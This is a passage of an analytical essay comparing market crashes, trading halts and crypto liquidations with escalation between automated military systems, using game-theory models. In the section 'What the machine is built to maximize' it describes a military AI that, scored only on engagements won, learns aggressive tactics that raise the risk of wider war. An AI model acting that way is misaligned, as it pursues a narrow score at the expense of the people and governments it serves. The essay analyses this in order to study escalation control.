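A different test came in July 2015, when technical failures shut two American exchanges at separate times in the same week while the others stayed open. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, found that liquidity did not change when one failure removed an exchange's voluntary liquidity providers. When the other failure removed the NYSE's designated market makers, liquidity fell across the whole market, even though their formal duties were mild. Bessembinder and colleagues caution that the closure removed more than market makers, because the NYSE is also the main exchange for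 the stocks it lists.

These results are about trading in general, and a sharp fall in prices is a harder test. *Do Designated Market Makers Provide Liquidity During Downward Extreme Price Movements?* (2025) found that market makers with duties supplied liquidity when one stock fell by itself. When several fell together, they took liquidity from the market and left slower traders to supply it. The duties therefore failed where they mattered most, since a fall in many stocks at once is more dangerous. One reason, suggested by Cespa and Vives (2025), is that a liquidity provider in an opaque market may sell along with everyone else because it cannot tell what is behind the selling.

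Voluntary market makers also have a mixed record. A study by Germany's central bank, reported by Markets Media, found that fast market makers in German share and bond futures typically pull out when volatility is high. According to Gousgounis, Mixon and colleagues (2025), in *Market Liquidity in Treasury Futures Market During March 2020*, the share of liquidity in US Treasury futures supplied by firms trading their own money fell that month as the pandemic spread. These firms still supplied most of the liquidity, and dealers' share rose.

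In *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?*, Mackintosh (2020) doubts the NYSE's claim that its market makers calm volatile days, and notes that they handle most of their order flow at the opening and closing auctions. Mackintosh is the chief economist of Nasdaq, which competes with the NYSE for listings, but the evidence on broad falls gives the doubt some support. Market makers' duties seem to make ordinary trading cheaper and encourage others to take part, but there is much less reason to think they would stop a crash.

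### Halts, price bands and placeholder quotes

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone without requiring anyone to buy. The NYSE introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and the current thresholds date from 2013. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day.

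The exchange, not the traders, halts trading, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law regards this central control as the essence of a circuit breaker. But control by a single exchange is not enough. In May 2010, the market fell too little to trigger the market-wide halt rule then in force. The NYSE slowed trading in some of its stocks under its own rules, but orders could still go to exchanges that had not slowed.

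Within two weeks of the crash, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator had proposed a five-minute pause that would apply to an individual stock on every market at once, according to SEC testimony. Since 2013, a more refined rule called limit up-limit down has replaced those pauses. It sets a moving band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. If the average is $40, nobody can sell below $38 or buy above $42, so the band limits how far each reaction can move the price. If the best prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes, which interrupts the cycle of reactions.

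The SEC also banned stub quotes, which are placeholder prices at which market makers never expect to trade. A market maker with a duty to offer prices at all times had been able to comply by offering to buy a share for one cent. In May 2010, automatic sell orders used up all the serious offers to buy some stocks and were then filled at stub quotes. Shares of large companies briefly sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Since December 2010, market makers have had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best available price.

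The market-wide halt was first triggered under the new thresholds in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The fall did not reach 13% on any of those days, which is encouraging, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. Governments and central banks were also announcing huge rescue measures in the same weeks.

Halts could also cause the selling they are meant to stop. An investor who expects trading to stop when the index has fallen 7% may hurry to sell at 6%, which pushes the index towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which it occurs even when every investor is rational. In the model, prices become more volatile near the threshold, and the chance of reaching it rises. A group of exchanges and trading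 firms that reviewed the American halts of March 2020 found no significant sign of the effect, though the exchanges were judging their own rules.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt when an index of large companies moved 5%, and a closure for the day at 7%. The market reached both thresholds on the rule's first day and again three days later, when it closed after less than half an hour of trading. The authorities then suspended the rule. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further drop of only two percentage points would close the market, so each investor had a strong reason to sell before the others. The American rule leaves six points between the first halt and the second. The design of a halt seems to matter as much as its existence, although Chinese share prices were already falling before the rule and would probably have fallen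 without it.

A pause can also stop traders who would otherwise correct prices. Many of the more than 1,000 pauses on one day in August 2015 were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Traders normally correct such a gap by buying the fund and selling the shares, but they could not do this safely while one or the other was paused.

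### Profiting from a rival's forced sale

Markets are adversarial even on calm days. High-frequency traders in the E-mini made about 34% of all purchases in which the buyer accepted the lowest price on offer, but about 58% of the last 100 such purchases before that price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues see this as a sign of quote sniping, or trading on out-of-date prices, which helps drive the speed race among trading firms.

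Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, showed that traders can also profit by making a crisis worse. In their model, one large trader has to sell, perhaps because a lender has demanded repayment. Rivals who know this sell too, wait for the price to fall too far, and then buy back.

Suppose a share costs $100, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by $1, while every 1,000 bought raise it by $1. A fund in trouble has to sell 10,000 shares. If it sells alone, the price falls to $90, and the fund gets $95 a share on average, or $950,000 in total.

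Now a rival sells 5,000 shares first. The price falls to $95, and the rival receives $487,500. The fund's sale then takes the price from $95 to $85, and the fund receives $900,000. The rival buys back its 5,000 shares for $437,500, and the price recovers to $90. The rival has gained $50,000 and the fund has lost the same amount, so the game between them is zero-sum, with a payoff correlation of −1.

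The rival can also start the crisis itself. If the fund's lender would force it to sell at $96, the rival only has to sell 5,000 shares, which pushes the price down to $95. If the fund has no such lender, the rival can buy back the shares it sold as the price rises to $100 again, and lose only fees. Other investors may also suffer. A second fund whose lender would force it to sell at $88 is safe if only the first fund sells, because the price stops at $90. If the rival sells too, the price falls to $85 and the second fund also has to sell.

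The example leaves out buyers who would see $85 as a bargain, and competition among rivals can reduce the profit. It still shows that traders can have a strong interest in instability, as long as it is temporary and the losses fall on someone else. The rival makes its money by buying back, so it needs the market to recover, but it does not need the fall to be small.

### Crypto liquidations in 2025 and 2026

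Cryptocurrency exchanges have much the same commercial motives as stock exchanges, including the desire to keep their customers, but far weaker common rules. The same coins trade day and night on many exchanges in different countries, and no authority can halt trading on all of them.

Many customers also trade with borrowed money. A trader who puts down $10 to hold $100 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. Some crypto exchanges have let customers hold positions worth 100 times their deposit, so a 1% fall is enough. The exchange's software therefore liquidates a position (sells it automatically) before the deposit is gone. Each sale pushes the price down and may trigger another. If a 1% fall forces enough selling to lower the price by another 0.8%, the loop gain is 0.8 and the fall eventually reaches 5%. At a gain of 0.9 it reaches 10%. A limit on borrowing lowers this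 gain before a crisis begins, whereas a trading halt only interrupts the loop once it is running.

On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped. Within 24 hours exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. It was the largest crypto liquidation on record.

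The exchanges' own rules made the damage worse. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token meant to be worth one dollar fell to about 65 cents while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' deposits at the price on its own market, so traders who had used the token as security lost positions that would have survived on another exchange. Some exchanges also closed winning traders' positions because the losing traders' deposits could not cover what they owed. A liquidity provider who had bought coins on one exchange and bet against them on another could lose one side of this hedge without warning, and then had good reason to stop trading. A shared clearing house with a default fund exists partly to prevent such forced closures.

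Binance evidently wanted to keep its customers, but it acted on that interest after the crash, when it paid them about $283 million in compensation.

A smaller cascade began on Friday, 4 December 2026. Traders were already selling because of warnings that advances in AI might threaten the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies. At about 5:30 p.m. in New York, bitcoin fell about 10% in 30 minutes, according to Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026). More than 500,000 traders faced liquidation during the sell-off. The total in EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026) covers the 24 hours to early Saturday and is about a fifth of the October 2025 figure.

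A 10% fall in the S&P 500 at most times of the trading day would have halted every American stock exchange for 15 minutes, but no common halt stopped bitcoin trading. Besides having weaker rules, bitcoin has no profits or dividends to anchor its price, and a threat to its encryption is a good reason to sell. Part of the December fall was probably a sensible response to news, and a halt would only have delayed that part.

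### Motive and enforcement

Common interest can sometimes stabilize a market. In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse, and a forced sale of its enormous positions would have hurt the banks that dealt with it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use the fund as an example of a trader whose rivals sold against it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the banks together, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion. Bear Stearns, another of the fund's banks, refused to contribute. The agreement worked because there were few parties, each had a lot to lose and could see what the others were paying, and they had several days and somebody to convene them.

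At 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, thousands of accounts were trading in the E-mini futures market, the exchange did not reveal who they were, and the last buy orders were disappearing within seconds. A firm that stayed could not tell whether others were staying, and could not have punished them for leaving. So in a fast crash, enforceable rules probably do much more for stability than anyone's desire for it.

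That wish has more influence on which rules exist. Exchanges and brokers helped write the 2010 trading pauses because they needed investors to return, and a trading firm can accept a halt because its rivals have to stop too. A five-minute loss of business is also easier to accept than a loss that might be permanent. But the SEC could have imposed the pauses on an exchange that objected, and once in force they applied equally to firms that were profiting from the fall.

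## Whether military opponents share an interest in stability

No outside authority can halt two armies the way a stock exchange halts trading, so only the two sides can keep a clash small. The claim that enemies share little interest in stability implies that they have little reason to do so.

### What enemies have in common

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the interests of two sides at war are completely opposed only in a war of extermination. In any other conflict, there are outcomes that both sides would rather avoid. He compared war with a strike, which employees do not win by bankrupting their employer. The most successful strike may be one that never takes place because the threat was enough.

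In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, had always known that enemies could have common interests but had assumed that these were separate from the conflict. The book persuaded Strachey that the common interests and the conflict are part of the same structure, since each side threatens the other with damage that both dread. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling argues that even vicious bargaining between antagonists requires some common interest.

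Military opponents share an interest in stability partly because war is destructive, as Fearon argues in *Rationalist explanations for war*. In the earlier example of disputed territory worth 100, war would have destroyed 20 that the two states could have divided. Powell (2006) describes this loss as a pie that shrinks once fighting starts. Some peaceful division would therefore leave both states better off than war would, however much they dislike each other, provided that neither enjoys fighting for its own sake.

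This argument assumes that each state acts as one person. Fearon sets aside cases in which leaders benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. A president who would lose office by backing down may not share the country's interest in ending a clash.

The common interest was probably strongest between the nuclear powers of the Cold War. Horowitz and colleagues cite the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1950s that the threat of mutual destruction gave both powers every reason to make accidental war less likely. Nuclear-armed states have since spent heavily on preventing unintended escalation, and no accidental war between them is known. But that record covers only a few countries and includes scares such as the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983.

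Two nuclear powers may even have a stronger motive for restraint than traders do. In the earlier example of 20 liquidity providers facing a crash, a firm that stayed in the market received only a twentieth of the benefit of doing so. When two countries face a war that would destroy both, each receives about half the benefit of its own restraint. They also have far more to lose than traders do. So the shared-interest claim seems to be wrong about what enemies want, at least when there are few of them and the war they fear is terrible.

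### A single engagement

A common interest in stability is harder to find in a single engagement between two ships. A missile either hits or misses, so anything that saves the target makes the attack fail. Both crews might prefer to withdraw, but they have no time to arrange it and no reason to trust an offer to do so.

Suppose two patrols meet and each is equally likely to win. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets −2, so the payoff correlation is −1, as in any two-player zero-sum game. Now suppose the encounter can also end in an escalation that neither government wants, in which each gets −50.

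| Chance of escalation | Payoff correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| 0.1% | −0.23 |
| 0.16% | 0 |
| 1% | +0.72 |

These figures weight each outcome by its probability, whereas the measure Γ used earlier counts every outcome equally. At a 1% chance of escalation, each side's average payoff is −0.5. Ordinary wins and losses contribute −3.96 to the average product of the two payoffs, and escalation contributes +25. Subtracting the product of the two averages (0.25) leaves a covariance of 20.79. Dividing this covariance by the variance, 28.71, gives 0.72. A 1% chance of escalation therefore gives otherwise complete opponents mostly common interests.

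The result depends on how bad the escalation would be. If each side lost only 5 from it, a 1% chance of escalation would leave the correlation at −0.88. Two countries' interests are still mostly opposed if they risk losing a few aircraft in a border skirmish, but not if they risk a nuclear war.

Whether military opponents share an interest in stability also depends on what each government believes about the risk. If one government puts the risk at 1% and its rival at 0.1%, only the first will think they have much of a shared interest.

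### What the machine is built to maximize

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, expect designers to build military AI to maximize the chance of winning. Escalation could then be the best immediate move even when it leads to a wider war.

The patrol example shows how this could happen. Suppose side A's program can use a cautious tactic, which wins half of its engagements and escalates 0.1% of them, or an aggressive tactic, which wins 60% of the engagements that stay limited but escalates 1% of the total. If the designers score the program only on engagements won and lost, the cautious tactic scores an average of 0 and the aggressive one 0.4, so the program learns to be aggressive. But the country also suffers the harm from escalation, and when that is included, the cautious tactic is worth −0.05 to it and the aggressive one about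 −0.10.

If side B's designers do the same, neither side keeps its advantage. If the chance of escalation then rises to 2%, each country loses an average of 1 per engagement, 20 times as much as when both were cautious. Both governments wanted to avoid this loss, but neither included it in the score.

The obvious remedy is to deduct points from the program's score for escalation. In this example the penalty has to exceed 44 points, and a designer who set it at 20 would still get the aggressive tactic. The program also has to encounter escalation in training. At a rate of 0.1%, escalation would occur on average once in a thousand simulated engagements, and only if the simulated enemy had a government that might escalate. Designers have little evidence to base that simulation on, since few such clashes have occurred.

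Older systems follow written rules and do not maximize anything, but most of their rules concern the contact they are tracking. The criteria in an Aegis doctrine statement, for example, do not cover how the other country's government would react to a shot. A commander who fears a wider war can still tighten the rules or switch off the automatic mode, so the shared interest in stability affects what the weapon does when someone has time to act on it.

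Trading programs have much the same gap, since a program scored on its own profit isn't penalized for the harm a crash would do to others. But the exchange's price bands and halts apply to its orders whatever it was designed to maximize.

### When one side wants some danger

A government that fears escalation may still want its enemy to think escalation is possible. A threat of certain war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, so Schelling proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance" instead. One side creates a risk that war will start without anyone choosing it, and leaves the other side to end that risk by backing down.

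His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other will not believe the threat. If the first starts rocking the boat, the second has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over even if neither wants it to. He compares brinkmanship to standing on a slope that gets steeper towards the edge, roped to an opponent, where either might slip.

Suppose B is certain to win the patrol engagement unless the encounter escalates. If it escalates, each side loses 50. Otherwise, B gets 2 by pressing on. B gets −2 by withdrawing, so if A can raise the chance of escalation above about 7.7%, B does better to withdraw. In the earlier calculation, where either side could win, a risk of 8% would give a payoff correlation of +0.96. A can therefore use their shared interest in avoiding disaster against B even when the two sides' interests almost fully coincide.

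Small risks suit this kind of threat better than large ones. If A misjudges B and B presses on despite a one-in-twenty chance of war, A still has a 95% chance of avoiding it. Schelling also imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that would start a war with a known probability each day until the enemy complied. He noted that the more automatic the box is, the less the enemy gains by waiting to see whether its owner will lose nerve. Automated weapons whose interactions nobody can fully predict could serve the same purpose. No government is publicly known to have deployed such weapons for this reason, although some have considered or built automated nuclear threats.

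But this kind of threat works only if the enemy has time to give way. If the risk is 1% a week, an opponent that takes three weeks to withdraw exposes both sides to a risk of about 3%. If it is 1% a second, an opponent that takes a minute exposes them to a 45% risk, and few armed forces could withdraw that quickly. A government that understood this would want the danger to be slow and visible, so it would have little use for a flash war. It might still cause one by accident if it deliberately raised tension where fast automated systems faced each other.

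Markets have only partial counterparts to Schelling's threat. Schelling mentions price wars and strikes, in which each party threatens damage that it would share. Banks negotiating the rescue of a failing fund could also let the risk of collapse grow in the hope that others would pay more. A predatory trader who pushes a rival into a forced sale also wants instability but hopes to avoid its cost, whereas Schelling's threat works because both sides are exposed to the damage.

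Enemies who know whom they are fighting can make a demand and stop applying pressure when the other side complies. Trading programs seem to have no close equivalent, because traders on a large electronic exchange usually do not know whom they are trading against. Adversarial intent can therefore make military systems less stable for a reason that has little to do with any lack of common interest.

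### Substitutes for a referee

The lack of an arbiter does not by itself explain why two sides would keep fighting when both want to stop. Fearon makes this criticism of theories that blame war on the absence of a world government in *Rationalist explanations for war*. If fighting harms everyone, these theories must also explain how the lack of enforcement prevents a deal.

Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* explains how two countries could get stuck in a cyber conflict that both want to end. Suppose country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information. B's automated defences trace the intrusion and attack A's systems, and A's defences attack back. When people on both sides notice and want to stop, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because whoever stops first is exposed to the other's attacks and neither can enforce a joint halt.

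The dilemma is milder if A and B can pause briefly. B could announce a ten-minute pause and extend it only if A also paused, which would limit what B could lose by going first. B would need a way to reach A, and A would have to understand the message. Governments have set up several arrangements that could help, though most are designed for people to use.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Could it work at machine speed? |
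|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Messages between leaders | No, because people have to write, translate and judge the messages |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Rules for ships and aircraft that meet, and a procedure for complaints | The rules could, if designers programmed them in, but the complaints could not |
| US-Russian line in Syria, 2015 | Flight-safety rules and calls between officers | The rules partly could, but the calls could not |
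| US-Chinese nuclear statement, 2024 | A promise that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | It does not need to, since its purpose is to keep that decision with people |
| US-Chinese AI incident channel, agreed in 2026 | Messages about AI incidents | Probably not, if officials have to write and interpret the messages |

The hotline was useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, American carriers launched aircraft to help it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why. Soviet forces could check at least part of the message by watching where the aircraft went. A denial of a missile launch, like the one Moscow might have received in 1983, would have been much harder to check in time.

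The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed years of dangerous behaviour, including two collisions between American and Soviet warships on consecutive days in May 1967. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at one another. Naval officers from the two countries also met every year to review incidents. By most accounts, serious incidents became much rarer. Both navies had an interest in preventing them, because a collision could kill sailors on both sides without gaining anything for either.

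The agreement reduced provocations, so fewer exchanges could start, but it could not force anyone to comply. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, though neither side fired. The two governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there, and both cared more about that than about avoiding minor damage.

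In Syria, the United States and Russia agreed on flight-safety rules in October 2015 and opened a telephone line between their officers. In April 2017 American officers used it to warn Russia before firing cruise missiles at a Syrian air base where Russians were present. In response, Russia announced that it was suspending the agreement, though contacts later resumed. A channel that depends on goodwill can therefore fail during a crisis, when it is most needed.

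The line faced its hardest test in February 2018, when a pro-government force that included Russian mercenaries attacked a post in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the force was not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed much of it, and Russia's regular forces stayed out. The calls probably helped keep the two militaries from fighting each other, but they did not protect the attackers.

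These calls took minutes, while the fighting lasted for hours. In the earlier example of a loop with a gain of 1.08, side A ran out of its stock of 100 in the 27th round. At one round a second, that would take less than half a minute, which is too short to explain the problem by telephone, so a hotline could only help prevent the next exchange.

In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). If both countries keep to this commitment, a fast conventional exchange cannot become a nuclear one without a person's decision. But both countries remain free to automate the warning systems that inform that person, and the commitment does not cover conventional weapons. Neither country can easily verify what the other has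 built.

### Talks on military AI in 2025 and 2026

Governments discussed autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025 at informal consultations, which had no power to adopt rules. The more formal talks, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, reached a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

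Any participating country can block an agreement under the consensus rule, whereas no American stock exchange could veto the trading pauses of 2010. Most governments at the Geneva talks apparently wanted binding rules, but the countries whose weapons matter most for a flash war were among those resisting them.

Talks between the United States and China went further in September 2026. American and Chinese security experts had warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They proposed making nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over major cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats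 leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. The White House said they had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese account added that AI must remain under human control. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way.

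Lonergan regards these arrangements as confidence-building measures and points out that they include no enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's AI development. Still, the two governments agreed to them while competing fiercely over AI, which is evidence that rivals can share an interest worth protecting. An incident channel could be especially useful after a malfunction, when one side wants to explain that it did not mean to attack. It would help less with what Horowitz and colleagues call inadvertent escalation, in which a country acts on purpose without realizing that it has crossed the other's red line. The other side might respond before anyone knew there was something to explain.

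### A circuit breaker for war

Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest in an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that treaties should require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. Brown commands an American infantry battalion, Gould is a mathematician who used to work in finance, and Hamilton is a former soldier and bond trader. Their circuit breaker would substitute for the referee and act without waiting for a telephone call. It would use an "escalation metric" based on factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and AI decision aids on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

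The proposal fits the problem well, because it would interrupt the whole loop at once and neither side would have to stop alone. But a stock exchange can use a public price to decide when to halt, and war has no equivalent. Each army hides how many troops and weapons it has, so the two would probably calculate different values for the metric. If A's system reached the limit a minute before B's, A would stop while B was still attacking, which brings back the dilemma the treaty was meant to solve.

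The suggested measurements, new fronts and extra troops, may also be too slow. These appear over hours or days, while two automated batteries could empty their launchers in less than a minute. A count of automated shots per minute would change faster, but it would be hard to tell a runaway exchange from an ordinary battle by that count.

The three also acknowledge that the breaker could favour an aggressor that achieves its aims while staying below the trigger. The danger may be greater than that suggests. Suppose the breaker halts automated attacks when the two sides' combined fire exceeds 100 shots in an hour. An aggressor fires 90 and seizes an island. The defender can then fire only 10 shots before the next one triggers a halt, which protects the aggressor's gain.

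They propose designing metrics that detect subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. They accept that a defender might suffer short-term defeats, and consider this better than a wider war. However, an exactly proportional response has a reaction factor of 1. If both sides claim to be defending themselves and respond in proportion, the loop gain is also 1 and the exchange never dies out. If each overestimates what it suffered by 10%, the gain is 1.21 and the exchange grows. For the exchange to die out, an exemption for defenders would have to limit them to a response smaller than the attack, and a government under attack is unlikely to accept that.

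A predictable halt could also make opponents rush to act before it, as Chinese investors did in January 2016. A commander who expects a halt in ten minutes has a reason to take as much ground as possible before then. A losing side might even trigger the halt on purpose to gain time.

The three cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for such a treaty. Its inspectors can count shells and watch a factory being dismantled. It would be much harder for them to prove that every copy of a program contained a breaker, and still did after the next update. The incentives also differ. A country that gave up its chemical weapons still had other ways to defend itself, but a country could lose a battle within minutes if its breaker worked and its enemy's did not.

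More modest versions need no treaty, because one side can end an automated exchange by not responding. It could program its weapons to stop firing automatically after a set number of shots and wait for a person, while still intercepting incoming missiles. This makes it less dangerous to stop first, and Scharre expects that militaries will have to create their own fail-safes in any case. A country with strong defences could probably accept such a limit, but one that depends on destroying the enemy's launchers before they fire could not, because it would be taking a serious risk if the exchange turned out to be the start of an invasion.

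## What game models show about opposition and stability

A weapon that stops firing after a set number of shots follows a fixed rule for ending an exchange. Game theorists have long compared such rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect and can base each choice on the other's last move. For two armed patrols, cooperating could mean holding fire and defecting could mean shooting. The best-known rule, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's previous move. It became famous around 1980, when it won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

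### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

Suppose A and B both follow tit-for-tat, and A fires once by mistake. In the next round, B fires back while A, copying B's earlier restraint, holds fire. Then A copies B's shot and B copies A's restraint. They keep taking turns firing until one of them makes another mistake. The loop gain is exactly 1, as it is when both sides respond in proportion.

Suppose each player does the opposite of what it intends 1% of the time. Let *p* be the chance that a player cooperates after the other has cooperated, and *q* the chance that it cooperates after the other has defected. If each player cooperates in a share *s* of rounds over the long run, then *s* = *ps* + *q*(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*). For tit-for-tat, *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.01, so *s* is 0.01/0.02, or 50%. Two players who want peace and intend to defect only to punish aggression therefore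 cooperate no more often than if they chose each move by coin toss.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections. If a player forgives one in three and still errs 1% of the time, *p* stays at 0.99 but *q* rises to about 0.337. The formula then gives 0.337/0.347, or about 97%.

| Share of defections forgiven | Rounds in which a given player cooperates | Rounds in which both cooperate |
|---|---|---|
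| None | 50% | 25% |
| 1 in 20 | 86% | 73% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 84% |
| 1 in 3 | 97% | 94% |

Under the generous rule, the players make as many mistakes as before, but each one does less damage. A chain of retaliation under strict tit-for-tat ends only when somebody accidentally fails to retaliate, so one mistaken shot leads to about 99 more on average, compared with about two under the generous rule.

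The difference between *p* and *q* measures how much more likely a player is to fire when the other has just fired, so it works as a reaction factor. For strict tit-for-tat with errors, the factor is 0.98 and the loop gain is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96. For the generous rule, the factor is 0.65 and the gain is 0.43. If only one side is generous, the gain is 0.64 and each side still cooperates in about 95% of rounds, so restraint by one side can provide most of the benefit.

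Forgiveness resembles a conservative default, since both mean holding fire when a reply might be justified. If the side receiving mistaken shots usually doubts that they were deliberate, a default of holding fire when in doubt will stop most accidental chains of retaliation. The default does nothing if a mistaken shot looks exactly like a deliberate one, but a rule that forgives one shot in three works equally well in both cases.

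An enemy can exploit forgiveness. In a standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. An enemy that alternates between attacking and holding back gets 5 for each attack, then 3 in the next round if the defender forgives it or 0 if the defender retaliates. If the defender forgives a fraction *f* of attacks, the enemy's average total over the two rounds is 5 + 3*f*, compared with 6 for cooperating in both. Alternating scores higher than cooperating when *f* exceeds one third, so a defender with these payoffs should forgive no more than one attack in three.

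The highest safe rate of forgiveness depends on the enemy's payoff from an unanswered attack. At a payoff of 5.5, the safe rate falls to one in six, which would still keep each side cooperating in about 95% of rounds. At 6, an enemy can exploit any forgiveness. The defender has to guess this payoff, and the enemy has good reason to hide it. Predictable forgiveness is even easier to exploit. For example, if a drone always holds fire when it loses its radio link, an enemy can jam the link.

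The repeated game also assumes that both players survive to play the next round. A ship that holds its fire after a missile attack may be destroyed before it can act again, so forgiveness suits warning shots, radar locks and border crossings much better than attacks on the weapons needed to retaliate.

### Two players who learn

A fixed rule keeps the same *p* and *q* however often an enemy exploits it. Many trading programs adjust their behaviour in response to results, as do newer electronic warfare systems that adapt to unfamiliar signals. If both sides learn, each change by one gives the other a reason to change. These adjustments may shrink until both sides behave steadily, or they may never end.

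Galla and Farmer simulated two players, each choosing among 50 moves. They drew the payoffs at random, with a chosen payoff correlation Γ (−1 for pure opposition, 0 for unrelated interests), and kept them fixed while the players learned. Each player gives every move a score. At each step, the player multiplies the old score by 1 − α and adds the average payoff the move would have earned against the other player's current mix of moves. The memory-loss parameter α ranges from 0, where the player forgets nothing, to 1, where only the latest result counts. At 0.1, a result from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as a new one.

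A second parameter, the intensity of choice β, sets how strongly the scores affect a player's choice of move. The player chooses each move with a probability proportional to *e*^(β × score). If one move scores 1 point more than another, the player uses it 2.7 times as often when β is 1 and 20 times as often when β is 3.

In some games both players settled on a fixed mix of moves. In others their play repeated in a cycle or became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grew until nobody could predict later behaviour. In the most complicated example, a player used a move heavily for a while and then almost never, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' payoffs also changed in bursts separated by calm periods, as prices do in financial markets.

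Learning tended to settle when Γ was near −1 and the players had short memories. Chaos became more common as Γ rose toward 0 and memories lengthened. In this model, then, two complete enemies settle down more easily than two players with unrelated interests. One possible explanation is that in a zero-sum game, when A gains by changing its strategy, B has a reason to change in a way that undoes the gain. When interests are less opposed, some changes by A lead B to respond in ways that encourage A to go further, so the changes can grow.

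But the most complicated chaos appeared under partial opposition, at a Γ of about −0.6, when players had long memories. Galla and Farmer did not know why.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) reports that players with long memories and a positive Γ usually settle into one of several stable outcomes, depending on where they started. Two governments that both want to avoid a war might therefore settle into habits that neither would have chosen.

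Economists have fitted this kind of learning rule to experiments in which volunteers played simple games for money, and the results suggest a low ratio of memory loss to intensity of choice. Galla and Farmer concluded that people's learning may fall in or near the chaotic range when interests are not fully opposed. They warned that the volunteers had only a few possible moves, so the ratio may differ in complicated games.

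### More players

A market has many participants, while a military standoff often has two. Sanders and colleagues extended the model to any number of players and found that each additional player enlarges the unstable region. With unrelated payoffs, learning settles only if α/β is greater than √((*n* − 1)*e*), where *n* is the number of players and *e* is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.5 for 101. With the same intensity of choice, 101 players must forget ten times as fast as two players for their behaviour to settle.

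The formula assumes that each player has an unlimited number of moves, and computers cannot test it well for large groups. Ten players with ten moves each would need 100 billion random payoffs. The simulations therefore stopped at five players with four moves each, and those results matched the theory less closely than the results for two players with 50 moves each.

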